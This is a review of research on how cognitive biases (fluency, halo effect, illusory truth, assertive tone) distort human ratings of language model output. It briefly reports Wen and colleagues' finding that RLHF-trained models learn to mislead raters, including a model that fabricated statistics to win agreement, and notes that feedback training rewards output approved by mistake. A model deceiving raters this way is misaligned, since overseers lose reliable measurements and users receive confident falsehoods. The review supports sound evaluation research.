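# Cognitive biases and rating noise in human evaluation of language models

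## How people judge language model output, and two ways they go wrong

In human evaluation of language models, people called raters read a model's output and score it, choose between answers, or list mistakes. Raters may be crowdworkers, professionals or ordinary users. Researchers and companies treat the raters' judgments as measurements of the model. These measurements can err consistently in one direction, which is called bias, or scatter in no particular direction, which is called noise.

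Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave each rater three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. The rater saw the question, the passage it concerned, both answers, and a language model's choice with an argument for it. One question was about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly chose the answer that publishers would end up with more money. Its argument read well and looked well sourced, with apparent quotations, named researchers, a year, and gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated. Even accurate figures would not have settled the question, since they concern national economies and not publishers' income. The rater still agreed with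 the model and gave the statistics as a reason.

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to be careful, and on average they used the full three minutes allowed. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater can read the model's short argument in full but can only search the passage for a phrase or two.

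Truthfulness means that a text's claims match the facts. The ground truth is the verdict of a method more reliable than the raters under study, which for these questions was three to five people reading without a time limit. The model in the example had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that a second model, trained to imitate human raters, scores highly. The raters did poorly even on versions without RLHF. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, was 41% in one comparison and 47% in another.

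Linguistic fluency is how grammatical, natural and well written a text is, and a false text can be as fluent as a true one. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in, which depends on the reader and the presentation as well as the wording. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Amazon's cloud division, draws on psychological research in which people more readily judge a statement true when it is easy to process. It treats the confusion of fluency with truth as a case of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people judge separate qualities. The halo effect is a cognitive bias, a systematic error that pushes judgements in a predictable direction.

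### Scoring, choosing and marking errors

Most human evaluation uses one of three tasks. In a scoring task, the rater rates an answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Many papers call any such scale a Likert scale, though strictly a Likert scale measures how far someone agrees with a statement. In a typical example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by whatever criteria they thought important. Each output's score was the mean of four ratings. Such scores are easy to average and compare, but there is no record of why raters gave them.

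A pairwise preference asks only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The best-known example is Arena, a public website where anyone can vote. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) sets out, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into ratings. It gives every model a strength, chosen so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. On the scale familiar from chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

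P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The effort raters put into a choice varies widely. Wen and colleagues suggest that crowdsourced votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work from their own occupation, some by models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

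Experts comparing two outputs can still overlook important criteria. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers chose between two AI-generated deliverables without knowing which model had made each one. When the researchers later asked about criteria they might have forgotten, many bankers acknowledged missing critical checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or fixed numbers.

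Error marking replaces the overall verdict with specific questions. Hosking and colleagues gave the same outputs to a separate group of crowdworkers, who answered ten yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the response was factually wrong, contradicted itself, or refused a reasonable request. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered an output's overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less. This may be partly because raters notice a refusal at once but have to look up a fact. The regression gave no weight to four of the ten error types, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so this result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to them.

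Asking specific questions does not remove the influence of a rater's overall impression, either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall opinion early and that it influences their answers to the separate questions, which is the halo effect again.

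### What the verdicts decide

Leaderboards are the most visible use of human judgments. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for everyday chat using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seven points ahead of the runner-up. If the ratings follow the chess convention and ties are ignored, a seven-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader to the runner-up about 51 times in 100. A lot of money and attention depends on such margins. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The company, when it was called LMArena, wrote that its users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

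Claims that a model matches a professional rest on the same kind of evidence. The tasks in GDPval come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in October 2025 that graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model on the test, to be as good as the human expert's or better. The top model reached roughly 74% in the 2026 conference update to *GDPval*, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in *Introducing GPT-5.5*. A win rate combines different strengths, so it doesn't show which model makes fewer mistakes. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy.

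It is also hard to separate accuracy from fluency in medical evaluations, where the stakes are higher. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, covered by the meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22.1% of physicians' answers. The gap could reflect better medicine, better prose or both, and an overall rating can't be used to separate them. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used Likert scales to assess factual correctness and completeness. They warn that researchers using these scales can conclude that a model is as factually thorough as a doctor when the raters were responding to its fluency.

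Developers also train models on human verdicts. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some user feedback with model developers. RLHF trains a model to produce output that raters approve of, including output they approve of by mistake.

Software now does some of the checking. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of how reasoning models learn, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or compile and test code, without anyone reading each response. Creative writing and answers to open-ended questions can't be checked this way, because several different answers may be good and their quality depends on context and preference. A language model can grade them, but its scores are still a proxy for what people wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues tested an automated grader on professional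 work and found that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Although these rates are close and the grader is faster and cheaper, the researchers still recommend comparison by human experts.

### Bias and noise in a score

A simple model keeps the two kinds of error apart. For one rater's score of one answer,

score = true quality + bias + noise.

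An answer's true quality is the score it deserves on the criterion being rated. Bias is the part of the error that raters share, such as extra points for polish. Noise is the rest of the error, which varies between raters and from one occasion to the next for the same rater, and averages out to zero over many scores.

Suppose raters score two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. One is polished but contains a false claim. Its true quality is 3, but its style adds 1.5 points to its average score. The other is correct but plain, with a true quality of 4 and no bonus for style. On average, the raters give the false answer 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the correct answer 4, so the false answer scores half a point higher.

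If raters err independently and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of σ, the noise in the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Going from 5 raters to 500 therefore divides the noise by √100 = 10. If σ is one point, the noise in the mean falls from about 0.45 points to about 0.045. The 1.5 points do not shrink, because each score of the polished answer contains them on average, and so the mean does too.

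Adding raters does change how often the correct answer wins by chance. The table assumes normally distributed noise, with σ still equal to one point.

| Raters per answer | Noise in each mean (standard deviation) | Chance that the false answer ranks first | The same chance without the style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 79% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.045 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

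With five raters, the correct answer still comes out ahead about one time in five. With 500, it practically never does, and the study reports its wrong ranking with a much smaller margin of error. In the last column, where noise is the only problem, adding raters makes the correct answer come out ahead more often.

More votes reduce the noise in Arena's leaderboard but don't correct biases that the voters share, so Arena is only partly right when it tells users that the leaderboard becomes more reliable the more they vote. Arena does take steps against some of these biases by hiding the models' names until after the vote and extending its rating model to adjust for style.

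The model is crude. Real scales stop at 5, so an answer already near the top cannot receive the full bonus. Raters also differ in how much style sways them. The average effect acts as bias, and the variation around it acts as noise. More fundamentally, "true quality" depends on the question being asked. Points for style are part of an email's quality if the question is whether it reads well, but they are bias if the question is whether it is accurate. Elangovan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want anyone to trivialise fluency.

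Noise is also easier to notice than a shared bias, because the same people give different scores when a researcher asks them again. Comparing scores doesn't reveal a shared bias, because 500 raters who all add 1.5 points for style will still agree closely with one another. To detect the bias, a researcher needs a ground truth, such as the verdicts of the untimed readers that Wen and colleagues relied on, or two versions of a text that differ only in style.

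## Why text that is easy to read feels true

Long before language models existed, psychologists tested whether changing how a statement looked, but not what it said, affected whether people judged it true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the highly visible statements true significantly more often than chance, and the less visible ones true at chance level.

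The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports d = 0.13, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The result is still interesting because participants had not seen the statements before, so ease of reading alone seemed to make them feel truer.

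### From ease to a verdict

According to the usual explanation, a text that is easy to process, for example because of a clear typeface, gives the reader a feeling of ease, familiarity or rightness. The reader attributes this feeling to the claim rather than the typeface, and so judges the claim true.

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, print fonts, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent as things that can make text or speech easier to process. Wording matters too. In an experiment described in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010), people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more likely to be true than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Text is also easier to process when it is coherent and when the rest of a sentence leads the reader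 to expect a word. Coherence and predictable wording are much closer to what a language model does well than colour is.

Facial muscle activity provides some physical evidence for the feeling. For *The face of illusory truth* (2025), Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues used electrodes to record the facial muscles of 75 students as they judged new and repeated statements. The students judged the repeated statements faster and relaxed the muscles that furrow and raise the eyebrows. The researchers took these reactions as signs of less effort, more familiarity and a slightly better mood. The reactions were weaker a week after the first reading.

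The best evidence for the third step comes from giving people a different explanation for how they feel. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) falsely told one group that images flashed too briefly to notice might affect their feelings. That group showed a smaller preference for repeated statements, as we would expect if people treat a feeling as evidence only when they think the claim caused it.

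Ease also seems to be relative, since in an experiment that Stump and colleagues cite, repeated statements seemed truer only when participants saw them mixed with new ones. Raters see a similar contrast when they compare a polished answer with a clumsy one, but much less of it when they score a long run of equally polished answers. This is an extrapolation from trivia statements to model output, and it may not hold.

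### Repetition has a better record than colour

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in 1977. As Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants rated the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In two later sessions they rated a mixture of old and new statements. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose each time, by as much for false statements as for true ones.

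Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In the first, which had 51 participants in the final analysis, people rated repeated statements 4.49 on average on a six-point truthfulness scale a week later, compared with 3.76 for new ones. The second encounter with a statement raised its rating the most, and each further one raised it less.

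Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke pooled 51 studies in a 2010 meta-analysis and estimated the effect at d = 0.39 when the same statements were compared before and after repetition, and at d = 0.53 when repeated statements were compared with new ones. The literature has grown a lot since then, and so have doubts about it. One review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which is a suspiciously high share.

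Repetition has a modest but very well-supported effect on any one judgment of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs of publication bias, but an effect of 0.37, on nearly the same scale as d, remained after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a repeated statement picked at random would be rated truer than a new one about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

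Several details matter for designing rating tasks. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between true-or-false answers and Likert scales, or between short and long times to answer. Warning people that some statements were false made no detectable difference either. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the effect persisted when participants were paid for accuracy, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were.

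These results apply only partly to raters, though, because raters usually read an answer once. The results apply most directly to popular misconceptions, which a rater may have seen many times before a model repeats them. The effect of repetition within a single text is less predictable. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which a newspaper article stated up to seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more credible, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

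The evidence on visual contrast is much weaker. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce a 2008 finding that an unexpected switch from faint print to clear print makes a statement seem truer. They ran two online studies, one of them preregistered, and in one condition had participants calibrate the colours on their screens. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast had made reading easier, but neither contrast nor a sudden change in contrast affected truth judgements.

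This result fits poorly with the four-step explanation, because the first step happened and the last did not. Participants may have read faster without feeling any difference, which would mean the second step did not happen. But the theory is hard to test if any such result can be explained by saying that participants didn't feel the difference. Aktepe and Heck combined their data with published studies and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

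Earlier estimates had already disagreed. Silva and colleagues list effects of visual contrast and graphic style that range from 0.12 in one study to between 1.09 and 1.65 in another. The range is so wide that either the effect depends on procedural details nobody has identified, or some of the estimates are flukes. Pictures that should make a statement easier to process without providing evidence for it have also failed to raise belief. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied entirely on whether the source was credible.

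Well-written prose has something in common with both colour and repetition. It can make a text easier to read the first time someone sees it, as colour can, and it helps readers understand the meaning as well as recognise the letters, as repetition does. The colour experiments don't show how strongly good prose affects belief, so measuring that requires experiments with chatbot text.

### Why would ease suggest truth?

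On one account, people learn to use ease as a sign of truth because, over a lifetime, they find that true statements tend to be easier to process. If so, they should also be able to learn the opposite link. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by training people on statements with obvious answers, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For one group, every statement in clear print was false and every statement in faint print was true. When these participants then judged statements whose answers they didn't know, they called the faint ones true more often. The reversal also carried over to repetition, so they called new statements true more often than repeated ones.

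Silva and colleagues found that training reversed the link less easily when they used repetition instead of colour. In a second experiment, which varied colour and repetition together, people who had learned to distrust clear print did not start to distrust repeated statements. The researchers suggest that a short training session cannot undo a link between repetition and truth that experience has reinforced for so long.

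A second explanation is that easily processed statements feel true mainly because they seem familiar, and people tend to believe what they think they have heard before. Silva and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they believed were repeats, whether or not they really were.

The referential theory, proposed by Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom, explains this effect by connections in memory. A statement refers to things a person already knows about. Some of these are connected in memory, such as "student" and "teacher", while others are not, such as "sailor" and "secretary". Repeating a statement strengthens the connections between its parts. Because the parts then fit together, the statement seems true and is easier to process.

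The best evidence for this theory comes from contradictions. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) report that Unkelbach and Rom found people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had read earlier than to new statements, but judged the contradictions less true. If ease alone produced belief, the contradictions should have seemed truer. Mikell and Powell ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,020 participants in total, on less direct implications. One pair combined the statement "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" with a true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated in 2003. They found that reading the first statement of such a pair could change how true the second seemed. A false claim in one answer might therefore affect a rater's verdict on a different answer.

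These accounts can all be partly right, and most of the experiments fit more than one. But the strong evidence that repetition makes claims feel true is not equally strong evidence that ease of processing does, because repetition also makes a claim familiar and strengthens its connections in memory. Clear print does much less of either.

### Knowing the answer does not always help

Repeating a claim raises belief in it even when it contradicts what participants know, as with "The fastest land animal is the leopard". To explain this, the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues wrote two models of how people use knowledge, which Schmidt and Heck (2026) examine in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. Here K is the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance of relying on how easy the claim is to read, and G is the chance of guessing "true" when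 neither happens.

In the first model, people search their knowledge and fall back on ease only if they find nothing:

P(accepts a false claim) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G.

In the second, ease comes first, and people consult their knowledge only when they do not rely on ease:

P(accepts a false claim) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

The difference is largest for people who know the most. Suppose a reader relies on ease with probability 0.3 and otherwise guesses "true" half the time.

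| Chance of retrieving the knowledge (K) | False claims accepted if ease plays no part | Knowledge first | Ease first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 6.5% | 33.5% |

An expert who knows 90% of the relevant facts is almost never misled by easy reading if they consult their knowledge first, but accepts a third of the false claims if they rely on ease first. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much the order matters when a developer hires specialists to check a model's work.

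Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second model but not the first. Schmidt and Heck varied the share of true statements in three experiments. Their results support the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, but they could not rule out the first model if people know different amounts about true and false statements. They also note that F may measure familiarity or coherence as well as ease.

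People can fail to use knowledge they have, and the task seems to affect whether they use it. Ye and colleagues found that the repetition effect was only 0.10 when participants had judged the truth of statements at the first reading, compared with 0.42 when they had done something unrelated, such as rating how interesting the statements were. The researchers suggest that being asked about truth early prompts people to recall what they know.

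### Is it a halo effect?

Ease of processing, the halo effect and attribute substitution are different processes and lead to different predictions, though writers on human evaluation often conflate them. Each can lead a rater to give a false answer a high score for accuracy.

Nisbett and Wilson published the best-known demonstration of the halo effect in 1977. Students watched a filmed interview with a college instructor who spoke with a European accent and came across as warm in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students generally did not believe that liking or disliking him had influenced these ratings.

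Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick use the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. A rater who should judge whether medical advice is correct might instead judge whether it sounds like something a doctor would say.

If ease of processing affects ratings, a rater's verdict should change when the text becomes easier or harder to read and nothing else changes. The effect should also differ between readers, since a sentence that is easy for a native speaker may be hard for someone else. A halo effect doesn't require a difference in ease. Any strong impression, good or bad, should affect ratings of unrelated qualities, so a rater's scores for tone, completeness and accuracy should rise and fall together. With attribute substitution, the accuracy score should follow whatever easier quality the rater is judging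 instead, and follow it more closely as accuracy gets harder to check.

Hosking and colleagues' raters saw extra factual errors in the mismatched responses, although these were no harder to read than before. A halo effect explains that result better than ease of reading does. The rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment who cited the model's made-up statistics looks more like an example of substitution, since it is much quicker to see that an argument contains figures than to find out whether they support it.

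Elangovan and colleagues treat mistaking fluency for truth as a halo effect, and this view has some merit. *Make It Short and Easy*, a paper on usernames and trust, explains that ease of processing is pleasant and that people tend to judge things more favourably when they are easy to process. Ease could therefore create a good overall impression of a text, which would then raise its score for accuracy.

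But pleasantness can't be the whole explanation, because easy claims don't look better in every respect. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake, and it rejects the idea that ease simply works as something positive. Clear print also made claims look false to the people Unkelbach had trained, and a pleasant impression should not have that effect.

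Mood seems to play some part. In one experiment that Stump and colleagues (2021) review, clear print made statements seem truer to people in a neutral mood but not to people in a bad one. In another, positive content made statements more believable without changing the effect of repetition. A halo effect seems to explain only part of why people mistake fluency for truth. Good prose can produce a halo if the rater first decides that an answer is good and then scores its accuracy to match. It can also affect the judgement of accuracy directly, so a rater who has formed no opinion of the whole answer, and is asked only whether one sentence is true, can still make the mistake.

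### When ease is good evidence

Treating ease as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach apply the philosopher Alvin Goldman's test, which counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that yields true answers more often than chance. They argue that relying on ease passes this test as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

In ordinary life, people mostly say what they believe, and a fact can be misstated in many ways, so people are likely to hear the true version more often than any particular false one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, provided that the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Truth can also affect how easy a statement is to read. In the first of five experiments in *Truth feels easy*, people found statements they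 knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false.

Bayes' theorem shows what the argument depends on. If a claim is easy to process, the odds that it is true become

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(easy if true) / P(easy if false).

Suppose that true claims are twice as likely as false ones to be easy to read. An easy-to-read claim that started at even odds then has a two-in-three chance of being true, so a reader is right to lean towards believing it.

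Suppose a writer produces true and false claims in equally good prose. Both are equally likely to be easy to read, so the fraction is 1 and the quality of the prose provides no evidence of truth. If 80% of the writer's claims are true, a well-written one is still 80% likely to be true. A reader who still uses the old value of 2 will double the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%, and will expect 11 errors in every 100 claims when there are 20. With human authors, the old value may have been roughly right in many fields, since it usually takes some education to write fluently about medicine or law. A language model can write fluently about either even when its claims are wrong.

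A claim can also be easy to read because the reader has seen it elsewhere, and this kind of ease may still be useful evidence about whether a model's claim is true. But good prose makes false claims easier to read too. Reber and Unkelbach think that people cannot tell the different sources of ease apart, although Silva and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they sometimes can. People can also learn to stop trusting a misleading cue, as Unkelbach's participants did, but those participants were told after each training statement whether they had been right. Raters who never find out which answers were wrong cannot learn this way.

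## Experiments on whether fluent and confident answers hide errors

A chatbot's answer is harder to judge than a one-line trivia statement because it usually runs to several sentences, can mix true claims with false ones, and has a tone. Since 2023, researchers have tested how people judge such answers, but some varied how confident the answer sounds (its assertiveness), while others varied how friendly the chatbot is or how well the text reads. They also measured different outcomes. People can like an answer, or trust the chatbot that wrote it, and still spot the mistake, so a style that increases liking or trust doesn't necessarily make them miss more errors. To test whether it does, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and count how often people accept them.

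### Confident answers and missed factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertiveness hides errors, and knew of no earlier work on the question in model evaluation. In their first experiment, crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about 900 outputs, covering flaws such as factual errors, harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition and wrong formatting. The crowdworkers saw more factual errors in "distractor" answers, which were written for other prompts. This suggested that an unrelated flaw can make an answer look less accurate, so a confident tone might make one look more accurate.

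To test this, the researchers had five language models write 1,500 new outputs, and varied the style with instructions hidden from the raters. One instruction began "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and its opposite asked for answers written "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two others asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for seven of the ten error types, leaving out the three rarest. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

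| Instruction to the model | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

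Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those outputs as in the cautious ones. Someone relying only on the crowdworkers would have concluded that an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

The researchers' error rates come from small samples, though. Their percentages match 6 wrong outputs out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. Chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten, so it is uncertain whether the assertive outputs contained more mistakes. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more mistakes in assertive text is somewhat better. The error rate they reported was 22 percentage points below the researchers' for assertive text and 5 points below for cautious text, and by a rough calculation chance would produce a difference that large between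 the two gaps less than one time in 20. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased either.

The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. With so little time, raters have to choose which claims to look up, and they may be less likely to check confident ones.

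Crowdworkers also missed repetition, which a rater can spot without looking anything up, so lack of time for looking things up can't be the whole explanation. They marked 1.2% of the assertive outputs as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For outputs generated without an instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence is a hint at most, because the researchers' 10.5% comes from only about six outputs.

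The instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead, falsely claiming that distilling removes the alcohol. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims. A rater with three minutes can check a larger share of the claims in a short answer, so the amount there was to check may explain part of the apparent effect of assertiveness.

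Changing the complexity of the language had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers found. They found slightly more in simple language, although they should have found fewer if easy processing made text seem true. But raters also perceived simple text as less assertive, which could have cancelled out any effect of easier processing.

### Confidence and overall quality

The evidence on whether people prefer assertive or complex outputs is correlational. Across the outputs, ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The people who rated overall quality were not the ones who rated assertiveness and complexity, so the correlations can't come from individual raters who were generous on every question.

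But Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether raters like an answer because it sounds assertive or find it assertive because it is good. The wording of the question makes the second possibility more likely, because raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. A response with good reasons is more persuasive and deserves a higher score.

Comparing the instructions gives better evidence of a cause. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one led to the lowest scores of all. However, a cautious answer that explains the wrong drink is worse, so raters were right to score it lower.

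Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's responses were more assertive. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the models' differences in developer, size and training data could also explain it. The comparison does show that a less assertive model can earn similar quality scores.

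### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Raters in that experiment could look things up. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people trust a model's answers when they can't check them. The researchers had 301 people in the United States read a model's answers to questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, on which people without expertise do little better than guessing. Others saw GPT-4o answer trivia questions.

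Participants read the model's explanation but did not see its internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They could then compare participants' confidence, the model's internal confidence, and the correctness of the answer.

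People judging a model's answers can fail at calibration, which is how well their confidence matches the model's accuracy, or at discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 55 out of 100 answers right. A person who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A person who gives every right answer 95% and every wrong one 75% separates them perfectly but is far too trusting, with an average confidence of 86%.

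Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested nine versions of the explanations, combining three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

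The overestimate in the first experiment may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which meant including more hard questions than a random selection would. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who expected a chatbot to do about as well as usual would have overestimated it here even if the style of the explanations had no effect on them. This objection doesn't apply to the result on length, which comes from comparing longer explanations with shorter ones.

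The study measured trust, and more trust doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors. If a long explanation adds ten points to a person's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, that person can still tell them apart as well as before. But people often have to decide whether to act on an answer. Someone who acts on any answer that seems at least 80% likely to be right will act on more wrong answers when their confidence in every answer rises.

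Steyvers and colleagues also found that people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations expressed doubt where the model's internal confidence was low and certainty where it was high. Tone was then evidence of accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the models' tone followed a hidden instruction, so a rater who treated it as evidence of accuracy would be misled.

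### Friendly chatbots have produced opposite results

A chatbot can be friendlier without sounding more certain or changing its grammar or clarity. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on conversational style by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

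People who got the more conversational version rated the information as more credible. Liao and Sundar suggest that this is because a conversational style weakens the belief that machines lack a human touch, a belief that otherwise makes people wary. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question.

Every participant got false information, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made true and false advice harder to tell apart. The style might have made true advice more credible too. Misplaced belief in ginger is dangerous for someone with cancer either way, but testing whether a style hides errors requires some correct answers for comparison.

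Liao and Sundar also tested a way for users to check the answer. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check the evidence, some had to click it before going on, and some had no icon or button. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

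Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closer to measuring missed errors. They compared warm and neutral chatbots in information searches and found that warmth made people agree more often with incorrect answers, even when fact-checking tools were available. Some users always checked and others never did, which is another reason to think that people who click a checking button differ from those who don't.

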